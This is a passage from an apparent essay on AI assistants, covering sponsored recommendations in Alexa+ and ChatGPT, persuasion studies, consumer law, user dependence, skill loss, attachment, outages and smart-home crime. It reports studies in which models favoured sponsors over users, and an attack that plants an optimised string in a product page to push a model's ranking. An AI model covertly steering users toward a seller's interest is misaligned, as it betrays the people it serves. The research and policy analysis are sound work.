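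Amazon has come closest to the mirror. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in 2025 that advertising in Alexa+ could help people discover things and serve "as a lever to drive revenue" (The Keyword's *Amazon explores bringing ads to Alexa+ AI assistant*). That August, Amazon began mixing sponsored suggestions with ordinary ones when people asked Alexa+ for product recommendations on Echo Show displays, according to Amazon Ads' *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025). MediaPost's *Amazon Brings Voice Assistant To The Web, Expanding Ad Reach* lists the other advertising formats, including "By The Way Voice Suggestions".

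In June 2026 Amazon added ads that let customers complete a purchase without leaving the conversation. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) gives the example of a hungry customer who sees a Papa Johns ad on the display on a Friday night. Alexa remembers the customer's favourite topping from past conversations, suggests a large pepperoni "for a relaxing night in" and places the order. This closely resembles George's morning, including the appeal to his need for rest. The differences are that the customer can see an advertisement, the pizza costs less than a trip to Hawaii, and there is no ten-minute limit.

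Amazon's pitch to advertisers is explicit that sellers can borrow the assistant's authority. Its sponsored prompts open a conversation about a product and act as "a virtual product expert", according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). Nearly 20 percent of shoppers who engage with a prompt go on talking about that brand, and adding prompts to one type of ad raises purchases by 6 percent. Amazon automatically enrolls advertisers with existing campaigns in the Alexa+ format. The increase reported in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) shows why the top place is worth paying for, though part of it may reflect better recommendations.

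Alexa for Shopping, which replaced the older assistant Rufus in May, can also automate routine purchases using what Amazon knows about a customer. This is silent commerce, about 25 years after the doll, though a person has to switch it on. Since November, invited customers have been able to buy and reorder by texting a contact called Alexa Shopping. Amazon has not said whether ads will appear in the replies (Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*).

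An owner could avoid all this by using his own agent to shop, but Amazon resists that. It sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over a browser agent that shopped on Amazon for its users, and it has blocked Meta's Muse. Constantin reports that Jassy considers outside shopping agents "still not great, nor more convenient". Jassy may be right about their quality, but an agent that skips the sponsored results also threatens Amazon's advertising income. Muse would not obviously serve the owner better, since Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

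### Is the profile the main lever?

Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received a few facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education, job status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81 percent higher than when they debated a person who had none. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 26 to 161 percent. Without the facts, the difference between GPT-4 and people was not statistically reliable, and human debaters did not benefit from having them. The results suggest that even a few personal facts can make a machine more persuasive.

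*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with almost 77,000 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Personalisation added less than one percentage point of attitude change. The models persuaded mostly by giving a lot of information in their answers, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An earlier study by Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), with more than 8,000 participants, likewise found that political messages tailored by GPT-4 were not reliably more persuasive than its best generic ones.

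The evidence that profiles work is older and somewhat stronger for shopping than for politics. Matz and colleagues (2017) showed ads to more than three million Facebook users and compared wording that matched their likely personality with wording that did not. The matching ads brought up to 40 percent more clicks and 50 percent more purchases. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook's software decides who in a target group sees which ad, so the groups may have differed in more than the wording they saw.

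*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested George's mirror more directly. About 2,000 people chose an e-book to keep, using either an ordinary search page or a conversation with one of five leading language models. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. With search, where sponsored books got better positions, 22.4 percent of people picked one, hardly more than chance. When the assistant promoted the books in conversation, 61.2 percent did. Most participants did not notice any steering, and a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

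Hidden advertising may even please people. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested a chatbot that worked personalised product placements into its answers on 179 people. Participants struggled to detect the ads and preferred the answers that contained them. Almost the only defence they tried was asking the chatbot to change its advertising settings.

These results suggest that, at least within a single conversation, manipulation depends more on how well the machine argues and whether the seller controls what it recommends than on the user's profile, which is close to Brey's ranking. But none of the experiments gave the machine months of memory or the trust that builds up over that time. They also tested what a machine says rather than when it speaks. The mirror uses George's data mainly to pick the morning on which he is tired, has money in his account and can get time off,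 and a profile may be far more useful for choosing that moment than for choosing the words.

It also matters whether a model resists a seller's instructions. Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested models in situations where the company's interest conflicted with the user's. Most of the models favoured the company in many of these cases. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, recommended a sponsored product 83 percent of the time even though it cost almost twice as much. Behaviour also varied with how well off the user seemed to be, so a user's profile could affect whether they were overcharged.

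### Convincing the shopping agent

If software does the buying, sellers need to persuade the software, and Brey's quotation marks around "convinced" begin to look unnecessary. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site and had agents based on several language models choose products from it. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags to measure how each affected the agents' choices. Price and ratings affected every agent's choices, though to very different degrees. The agents also favoured certain positions on the page for no good reason, and these positions differed between models. They were more likely to choose a product endorsed by the platform and less likely to choose one tagged "sponsored". When another AI lightly rewrote a product description to appeal to the agents, some sellers gained substantial market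 share.

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) inserted an optimised string of characters, meaningless to a human reader, into the product page of a fictitious coffee machine. A model that had almost never recommended the machine then usually listed it first. Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary sales psychology on models. The models recommended a product more when its description claimed that many other people had bought it, but less when it was presented as scarce or exclusive. Sun Travel's ten-minute deadline might therefore work better on George than on his agent.

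In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers had customer agents deal with business agents in a simulated market. The customer agents strongly favoured the first acceptable offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of having a better product. Human shoppers sometimes do this too, but not all in the same way at once. If millions of people use agents built on the same model, a seller who finds a weakness in that model can exploit all of them.

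The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably less susceptible to the tricks. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that people hardly responded to the sponsored tag but agents did, so honest labels that software can read may protect shoppers better than labels meant for shoppers to read themselves.

### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI outright. It has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the share for breaking the disclosure rules of Article 50. The ban on manipulation applies only if all of the following are true:

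1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These aim to distort a person's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision he would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

George's mirror would probably be legal. Concealing the commission might count as deceptive, and the deadline leaves him little time to think, but a $900 holiday within his budget is hardly significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other laws are not in themselves manipulation. A second ban protects people whom a system exploits because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. It might cover the child with the doll, but not a man who is merely tired.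 This ban also requires significant harm, and the loss of pocket money may not qualify.

Older consumer law fits the mirror better. Since 2005, an EU directive has prohibited traders from forcing a quick decision by falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time. A 2019 amendment bans undisclosed paid placement in search results. If the ten minutes were invented, or if an assistant's answers count as search results, Sun Travel or the mirror's maker could be in breach without any proof of serious harm. Neither rule would apply if the deadline were real and the small commission were disclosed.

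The duty to disclose whom an agent acts for, which would have covered Dimitrios's D-Me, mainly concerns the people an agent contacts for its owner. A mirror that speaks to George partly for Sun Travel arguably acts on the company's behalf, and it would be useful if regulators interpreted the duty to cover such cases.

Brey held that a well-designed device would bar third parties from influencing its knowledge base and from seeing private information. By the end of 2026, this safeguard has weakened. Claude and the more expensive versions of ChatGPT come close to meeting Brey's condition. Free ChatGPT doesn't let sellers influence its answers or see the chats, but OpenAI can use the chats to sell ad space below the answers. Alexa+ lets sellers buy places among its suggestions and labels them. Given the e-book experiment, keeping ads separate from answers, as ChatGPT does, probably protects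 people more than any label does, but no law requires this separation.

### Proposals for a duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want to regulate the relationship between companies and users instead of individual tricks. Doctors, lawyers and trustees owe their clients loyalty because the clients depend on them and cannot check their work. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies that collect personal data should be "information fiduciaries" with similar duties. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Richards and Hartzog proposed forbidding companies to design tools or process data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Under such a rule, nobody would have to prove that George suffered significant harm, only that the mirror put Sun Travel's interests ahead of his.

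Khan and Pozen (2019) raised the main objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They argued that a company that depends on advertising income already owes its shareholders loyalty, so a duty to users that left the business model alone would be either weak or impossible to keep. They preferred to change the market itself, for instance through competition law. The objection is strongest when applied to social networks, whose users are not exactly clients. It is weaker for an assistant that books, buys and writes for a person, because human agents do the same work, and the law has long required them to put their principals first and not to take secret commissions.

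A version of the idea reached the US Senate in December 2018 as the Data Care Act, but Congress never passed it. In *AI Loyalty*, Aguirre and colleagues (2020) extended the discussion to AI systems and asked that developers at least be open about whose interests a system serves.

In April 2024 Iason Gabriel and a large group of colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. It defines an assistant as misaligned when it disproportionately favours the assistant, the user, the developer or society at the expense of another of the four. Doing what the user wants is therefore not enough to make an assistant aligned. George's mirror favours its developer over its user, and an assistant that helps its owner cheat a stranger favours the user over society. Unlike "serve the user", this definition gives a reason why an assistant may refuse some requests. But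 a developer has to earn something, and the definition does not settle whether a labelled pizza advertisement favours the developer disproportionately.

Companies answered that question separately over the next two years. Anthropic excluded ads, OpenAI kept them apart, and Amazon built them into the conversation. Lawyers and consumer groups sought firmer safeguards. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the law of human agents and warns that its usual tools, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may work badly on software that acts very fast and on a very large scale. Consumer Reports and Stanford researchers started the Loyal Agents project to work out how a shopping agent could demonstrably act for the consumer. No general duty of loyalty for AI assistants has become law in the EU or the United States.

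European financial law offers a more modest model. Since 2018, investment advisers in the EU who keep commissions from the firms whose products they offer can stay in business, but they may not call their advice independent. A similar rule for assistants would leave advertising legal and still let people see which assistants are independent of sellers. It would also preserve the free versions, which OpenAI defends as a way to give more than a billion people access to AI. However, people with little money would mostly get the assistants that are not independent, and an unnecessary $900 holiday would hurt them most.

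## Dependence on assistants: outages, lost skills and attachment

An assistant that earns no commission can still harm its user by becoming indispensable. People may depend on one because they need it to get something done, because they no longer have the skill it replaced, or because they have grown fond of it. Each kind of dependence needs a different remedy. The critics of ambient intelligence wrote mostly about the danger that a service would stop working, less about lost skills, and very little about attachment to assistants.

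### The bus crash in Florence

The second story in *Dark scenarios* follows Martin Schmitt, 77, and his wife Barbara, 75, who live in an Alpine village built for older people and full of ambient technology. They are touring Florence by bus when a child hacks into the city's traffic management system and the lights at a major junction turn green in all directions. The driver swerves to avoid the oncoming cars and hits a lamppost, injuring 24 of the 46 tourists.

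Many of the passengers wear health monitors that send their vital signs and medical records to the rescue services. Some monitors are incompatible with the Italian system, so the rescue centre assumes only 32 people are on board and sends too few ambulances. The bus's alarm signal stops after three minutes for lack of power. The centre mistakes this for a sign of fire and sends the fire brigade unnecessarily. Paramedics almost give an uninjured man an injection because he has picked up someone else's monitor.

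Monika Klein, who is 84, has an old monitor because her health insurer refused to pay for the latest model. The paramedics therefore have neither her record nor her current data, and she isn't on their automatic list. When one asks how she feels, she says she is only exhausted, and they leave her on a bench by the road. She has internal bleeding and dies on the way to the hospital. Martin complains that paramedics have come to rely so much on the monitors that they can't make the simplest diagnosis.

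Meanwhile the Schmitts' daughter Heike is on a subway train in Germany when she receives alarms from both parents' monitors at once. She can't call them, because in an emergency the monitors block calls from anyone outside the rescue, and the hospital then makes patients switch their devices off. She leaves messages for three hours, then traces her parents through her father's travel data, which he had let her see. An aunt gets the same alarms because Martin forgot to take her off his list, and becomes so upset that her own monitor alerts her doctor. The SWAMI team concluded that automatic alerts can add to the confusion, and that the promise of constant contact "leaves the user helpless when communication is needed but not possible".

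Smaller moments in the scenarios show the same dependence. The Schmitts remember to charge their devices before this trip because the batteries ran out on the last one and they lost what Martin calls "our identity". Burglars steal a wrist communicator from Claire, a friend of the estate agent Maruja, and destroy the home computer that held its back-up. Claire had chosen not to store her profile online, so she has to train a new device from scratch. Maruja would feel completely lost without her locator, and recently wandered into a dangerous part of the city because she forgot to authorise an update. Dimitrios, in ISTAG's more cheerful story, merely tried to ignore the data he lost in a server crash.

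In a 2005 report on profiling, FIDIS, an EU-funded research network on identity, asked whether people's dependence on the "magic" space of ambient intelligence would "prove fatal once this space ceases even momentarily to exist". It didn't answer the question, because the report dealt with privacy and security and left other risks for later.

The hacked traffic lights were not much of a prediction, since a footnote in the scenario cites news reports of people doing this in 2005. The aftermath of the crash is more original. Each service acts on a signal from another machine that it cannot independently check, so a flat battery is treated as a fire and a missing record is taken to mean that a passenger is healthy.

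### When the service stops

The most widely felt test of the FIDIS question so far came on 19 October 2025, when a fault hit Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to much of the internet. Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the address entry for DynamoDB, one of the company's databases. Other programs find the database through this entry in the domain name system, the internet's address directory. Two automated programs were updating the entry at the same time. One was running very late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left the entry empty. The automation could not repair it, so engineers had to fix it by hand. The database was back within three hours, but the failures that followed lasted until the next afternoon, more than 14 hours after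 the start.

*Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (Chan, 2025) lists products that users reported as broken, including Alexa speakers, Ring doorbell cameras, the messaging service Signal and the McDonald's app. Some of Eight Sleep's internet-connected beds got stuck upright or overheated, according to The Express Tribune's *AWS outage leaves Eight Sleep smart beds stuck and overheating* (2025). Amazon's business customers were in something like Heike's position, because they couldn't report the problem on Amazon's support website. The site had switched to another region as planned, but a faulty component then locked out legitimate users.

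Most of the harm was inconvenience and lost business, so the word "fatal" does not fit. But the dependence was hard to see. Patrick Burgess, a security expert whom Chan interviewed, said users struggle to work out what has gone wrong because "we don't see Amazon, we just see Snapchat or Roblox". Brey had worried that people would not notice the computers around them. In this case people knew they owned a smart bed, but few would have known that it needed a database in Virginia.

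Something closer to the Florence junction happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affecting 130,000 homes and businesses put out many of the city's traffic lights. Fortune (2025) described videos of Waymo's driverless taxis stopping in the middle of junctions, forcing other cars to swerve around them. Waymo later explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that so many had asked at once that the answers came late. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen. A substation fire caused the power cut, whereas the scenario involved a hacker, but the scenario's rescue centre failed in a similar way because it relied on a distant source of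 information when that source was least dependable.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at the same time, which Walker (2026) described as unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI had a routing error that lasted about half an hour, followed by a second round of errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Nobody has confirmed a common cause. But the apology suggests that a second assistant may not be a reliable back-up, because companies that compete for users may rent computers in the same building.

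Always-on agents have had shorter interruptions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Issues* (2026) records a problem with Dots on 5 November, and IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 1 December 2026* (2026) records 55 minutes of trouble with Dots and ordinary chats. For ChatGPT as a whole, Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* counted 22 incidents in the twelve months to 3 September, with 22 hours and 29 minutes of downtime, or about a quarter of one percent of the year. The figure is rough because the site relies on users' reports, but a human assistant would usually be away for longer.

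The comparison makes the software look better than it is in two ways. An outage can stop many people's software assistants at once, while human assistants don't all fall ill on the same morning. People also usually notice when a chatbot does not answer, whereas someone who has asked an agent to watch for an urgent email may not notice that it stopped watching for an hour. The Florence scenario has too many alarms, but for an agent that works in the background, a missed alert is probably more dangerous.

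### Needing a machine instead of a person

Dependence on a machine can also replace dependence on other people. The SWAMI team recognised this and listed technology for independent living in old age among the applications in the Florence story. The Schmitts travel to Italy in their late seventies partly because their devices remind them what to take and monitor their health.

Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater (2018), in *Accessibility Came by Accident*, studied 346 reviews of Amazon's Echo that mentioned users with disabilities, and interviewed 16 people with visual impairments who used smart speakers. Many valued the speaker because it let them do things such as controlling the lights or looking up information without asking anyone for help. Amazon had not designed the Echo mainly for them. The evidence is somewhat one-sided, because people who gave up on the device, including those whose speech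 it could not understand, were less likely to write a review or volunteer for an interview. Still, it fits with the benefits SenseCam and Meta's glasses have had for people with memory loss or blindness.

"Dependence" is a poor word for such users' reliance on an assistant, since most of them relied on somebody or something before. However, an outage affects them more. If Alexa fails, most owners can get up and press the light switch, but someone who can't reach it has to wait for help. An assistant that gives people independence therefore needs a better back-up than one that saves them a few steps.

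### Routines and the loss of skills

*Invisibility and the Meaning of Ambient Intelligence* (Crutzen, 2006) gives the early literature's fullest account of what constant use does to people. Cecile Crutzen, a Dutch computer scientist, argued that people build a familiar tool into their routines until it becomes "mentally invisible", and then stop questioning what it does. She accepted that people need routines, since anyone who had to decide everything afresh could hardly act, but she wanted room for doubt. She borrowed from the philosopher Martin Heidegger the idea that people notice a tool again when it breaks or goes missing, so on this view an occasional outage is useful.

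Crutzen worried more about people losing a critical attitude than about them losing an ability. The FIDIS researchers came closer to the second concern when they asked whether people would become less able to react to new information. The clearest early example of a lost ability is SWAMI's paramedics, who lost a skill through using the monitors.

A study of Polish doctors found something similar about twenty years later. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the system arrived and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience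 is unlikely to explain the decline.

It may have other causes, though. The study was observational, and the total number of colonoscopies at the centres rose sharply after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. It may be more plausible that doctors used to the highlighting looked less carefully without it. If so, the loss might be easy to reverse, but it would still matter to the patients examined without the AI.

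Experiments with learners give firmer evidence, because researchers can assign people at random. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues reported on nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey who practised mathematics in four sessions. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a tutor version, which gave hints prepared with teachers and was instructed not to give away the answer. The third had only their books and notes. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48 percent higher than the books group, and the tutor group scored 127 percent higher. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the books group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the books group. The students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had learned less.

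The experiment covered one school and used a 2023 model that often got the problems wrong. A more accurate chatbot would improve the practice scores, but copying correct answers would not obviously teach students more than copying incorrect ones, and they would, if anything, have less reason to check.

Two studies from 2026 extend the result to adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the largest gap in questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the quiz than those who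 had it write all the code. The sample was small, and the quiz came immediately after the tasks, so the experiment does not show what happens over months of work. The result is credible partly because Anthropic sells programming assistants and had no commercial reason to want it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu, Christian and colleagues, reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants did better while they had AI help. When they lost it after only about ten minutes of use, they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. People are unlikely to lose a skill that quickly. The effect looks more like a lost willingness to struggle, which is close to what Crutzen described. We can't tell from the experiments how long the effect lasts, and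 people may give up more readily on a researcher's exercises than on work they care about.

AI can also build skills. Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in an active classroom, switching the order between groups. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, typically in less time. The researchers compared only two lessons and tested students straight afterwards, but the results show that the software itself does not prevent learning.

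The best workplace evidence comes from outages. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company, where an AI system suggested replies during chats. The system raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by about 15 percent on average, and by much more among novices. When it went down, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than before they got it, and those who had used it longer had improved more. They had apparently learned from the suggestions, perhaps partly because they had to read each one and decide whether to send it.

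Whether people keep their skills seems to depend on how much of the thinking they still do when they use an assistant. The hint-giving tutor, the programmers' requests for explanation and the suggested replies all kept people involved. An always-on agent usually doesn't, because its main purpose is to take work away from its user. Its makers would have to add teaching deliberately, and many users would be annoyed to get hints about a form they wanted the agent to fill in.

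Losing a skill to a machine is often fine, and people who use a calculator rarely regret losing long division. The warning in the Florence story applies to skills that people need when the machine is missing or wrong, such as diagnosing a patient without a monitor. Judging an assistant's work is one of these skills. Users who can't tell whether a contract or a tax form is correct can't use even a good override well.

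### Growing fond of the machine

The SWAMI team sorted the issues in the Florence scenario under eight headings. One is dependence, but none concerns feelings for a device. Claire loses time when burglars take her trained communicator, but nothing in the story suggests that she misses it. ISTAG's experts came a little closer to the subject of attachment in 2001, when they wrote a marginal note about giving D-Mes the appeal of a Tamagotchi, but they saw the need to feed a device as a way to build a business.

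Evidence that people become attached to machines was available at the time. In 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA, a simple program he had invented that imitated a therapist. In the late 1990s Sherry Turkle was studying children's feelings for Tamagotchis and other electronic toys. The critics probably overlooked attachment because they defined ambient intelligence by its invisibility, and people don't easily become fond of something they hardly notice.

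*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI, reports the most detailed trial of how talking to chatbots affects people. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal conversations, practical ones or a free choice of topic.

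The assigned conditions made fairly small differences. Voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text at first, but this advantage shrank with heavy use. Personal conversations were linked to slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence. Practical conversations were linked to more dependence among heavy users, so an assistant that only helps with errands is not necessarily safe. The clearest pattern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people at the end of the study.

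That pattern does not prove that the chatbot caused the loneliness. Participants chose how long to use it beyond the minimum, and lonely people may have wanted to talk longer. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was also no comparison group without a chatbot.

In trials with more than 3,500 people, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. People liked a moderately relationship-seeking model best and became most attached to it. A month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health, although many wanted to continue. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, however, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the effect recurred each day over a week. Both findings can be true if a conversation relieves loneliness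 for an evening without changing much else in a person's life.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition and on software that classifies conversations, which can easily miss rare cases or flag conversations that show no such attachment.

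Many of these people became visible after 7 August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older and warmer model, from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested, some in words normally used about a death, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt different from, and stronger than, their attachment to earlier technologies. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. That was probably hundreds of thousands of people, and new protests and petitions followed.

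Lai (2026) analysed nearly 1,500 social media posts from the first protest and found that some people had lost a companion while others had lost a tool that their work was built around. Those who lost a tool had much the same complaint as Claire. The loss of a companion has no precedent in SWAMI's scenarios, and it needs a different remedy because a person who misses a particular character does not want an equivalent one. Attachment also gives a company power over its users, who will put up with higher prices or more advertising before they leave.

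### Back-ups, moving house and leaving

The SWAMI team recommended a "conventional" back-up with at least a basic level of service wherever the public relies on a system for something vital, such as emergency care, and the system is vulnerable or doesn't cover everyone. *Safeguards* recommends that a new private device load its owner's preferences and contacts from a back-up service, such as a server at home, so that its owner doesn't have to repeat the training. The team also thought people should be able to make a "graceful exit" from ambient technology whenever they chose.

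Conventional back-ups exist mainly where the law requires them, which weakens them as a remedy because the law covers only some vital services and leaves the rest to the makers' discretion. Since 2018, the EU has required new car models to be able to call the emergency number after a serious crash, sending the car's location and opening a voice line so that an operator can ask the people inside what happened. A voice line might have saved the fire brigade a trip in Florence. Since January 2025, EU banks and insurers have also had to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical computing services. No similar rule protects a person whose assistant pays the bills. Eight Sleep added Bluetooth control to its beds soon after the Amazon failure, but by then customers had spent a night in the heat.

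Companies have adopted almost all of the recovery remedy, but only for customers who stay with them. A new phone can restore its owner's contacts, settings and apps from an online backup in about an hour. An assistant in the cloud needs no restoring, since its memory was never on the stolen phone. Claire would have lost nothing, but she would have had to store her profile with a company, which she had refused to do, and few people run the home server that the SWAMI team suggested.

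Moving to a different company is harder, although it became easier in 2026. ChatGPT users have long been able to download their chat history. In March 2026 Anthropic offered a simple way to move stored facts from another chatbot to Claude. The user pastes a prepared request into the old chatbot, which lists what it has stored, and then pastes the result into Claude. The same month, Google released a similar tool for Gemini that also accepts uploaded chat histories. Claude's users can export its memory as text in the same way.

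These tools would have spared Claire much of the retraining, but the old assistant writes the list, and its user has no good way to check that it is complete. The list also doesn't transfer the accounts a user has connected, the tasks an agent is in the middle of, or the permissions the user has granted it. For an agent like a Dot or a Muse, these may matter more than the list of facts.

European law has a similar limit. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right to receive personal data they have provided to one company, in a machine-readable form, and transfer it to another. EU regulators interpret "provided" to include data that a service has observed, such as activity records, but not what it has inferred from them. A person can therefore transfer the two years of records behind a D-Me but not the profile that the D-Me made from them, which is the part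 that takes time to build. People can ask to see the inferences under a separate right of access, but that right doesn't require a format that a competitor's system can use. Portability is therefore broad for what users have said, patchy for what an assistant has concluded about them, and mostly missing for what it does on their behalf.

The graceful exit has not been adopted in any meaningful form. Users can close their accounts at any time, but an agent that has answered someone's email for a year leaves behind correspondents, subscriptions and unfinished errands, and nobody is obliged to help the user take these over. Even a partial exit can cause trouble, as Martin Schmitt finds in Florence. He had forbidden his health services to share some of his data after a scandal over illegal trading, and the hospital treats his scratches only after he signs that it isn't liable for any harm from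 the treatment.

The SWAMI team assumed that the user would be the one to leave, but the company withdrew GPT-4o twice, first without warning and then with about two weeks' notice. A longer notice period would take some of a company's computing power, but it would help both people whose work relied on the model and people who were attached to it. For those who were attached, a copied list of memories is a poor substitute for the model, and it is unclear whether any technical safeguard would be a good one.

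## Hacked homes and traded profiles

Criminals can deprive people of a device they depend on, just as a power cut or a company's change of plan can. The SWAMI team wrote two stories about this, one set in a family's house and the other in the boardroom of a company that sells profiles of almost everyone. Similar crimes have since happened, though mostly to different kinds of victims. With AI assistants, a single message may now give an attacker access to the owner's mail, money and front door, a danger that neither story contains.

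### The Sebastianis' smart home

Paul Sebastiani, the husband of the estate agent Maruja, works for a company that guards buildings remotely. He is at the office when his wrist communicator alerts him to an intruder at home. The door cameras show only a still picture from half an hour earlier, his teenage son Ricardo doesn't answer, and the guards he sends can't access the security logs. The alarm no longer calls the police automatically because there were too many false alarms. Then Paul gets a message telling him to click on a link if he wants his house systems to work again.

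Ricardo is safe and enjoying himself. A folded carpet stopped the door of his father's study from closing, so he walked in, fooled the iris scanner with a printout of his father's eye and spent 200 euros in his father's name. He also got into the drinks cupboard, whose code is his parents' wedding anniversary. *Dark scenarios* points out that the house uses different security systems for different purposes. This is untidy, but it means Ricardo has to get past each one separately. Nothing suggests that the blackmailer, who controls the alarm and the cameras, can also read Paul's files or spend his money.

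The blackmail had a precedent in ransomware, which blocks a computer until the victim pays. Ransomware dates to 1989, when a biologist mailed infected floppy disks to thousands of people and demanded $189. The team added the idea of aiming it at a house. In 2016 researchers at Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, showed that this could work when they locked a smart thermostat and demanded a bitcoin. In January 2017 criminals disabled the system that programs room keys at an Austrian hotel, which paid about 1,500 euros and planned to return to ordinary locks. In December 2019 a stranger spoke through a Texas couple's Ring camera and threatened them unless they paid 50 bitcoins, then worth more than $350,000.

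The FTC later alleged that attackers got into about 55,000 American Ring accounts over about fifteen months, often by trying passwords that had leaked from other services. A breach at one company could therefore give attackers access to the cameras in a customer's home years later.

Even so, criminals have rarely held whole houses to ransom. Organisations paid most of the $814 million in ransoms that the research firm Chainalysis estimated for 2024. A family can reset a thermostat or throw it away, while a hospital that can't read its records endangers patients every hour. The team predicted the mechanism correctly but was mostly wrong about who the victims would be. Families could still become targets if their locks, heating and payments all depend on one account.

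### Suspected because of a profile

On the same day, Paul's boss tells him that the police have informally asked the company for all its data on him. She believes he is innocent, but she can't propose his promotion to the board while the police are interested in him. According to the team's legal analysis, a small part of his profile probably matched that of an offender. EU data protection law at the time gave people the right to see and correct their data, but it did not apply to criminal investigations.

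NBC News reported a similar case in 2020. Zachary McCoy, a Florida man who recorded his bicycle rides with an app, had passed a house three times within an hour on the day it was burgled. The police asked Google which phones had been near the house, and his was among them. Google warned him that the police wanted his account data, and he had to hire a lawyer before they dropped the request. Google has since moved this location history onto users' phones, so it can no longer search everyone's movements for the police. This protects people like McCoy better than a right to correct the record, because the police drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate record.

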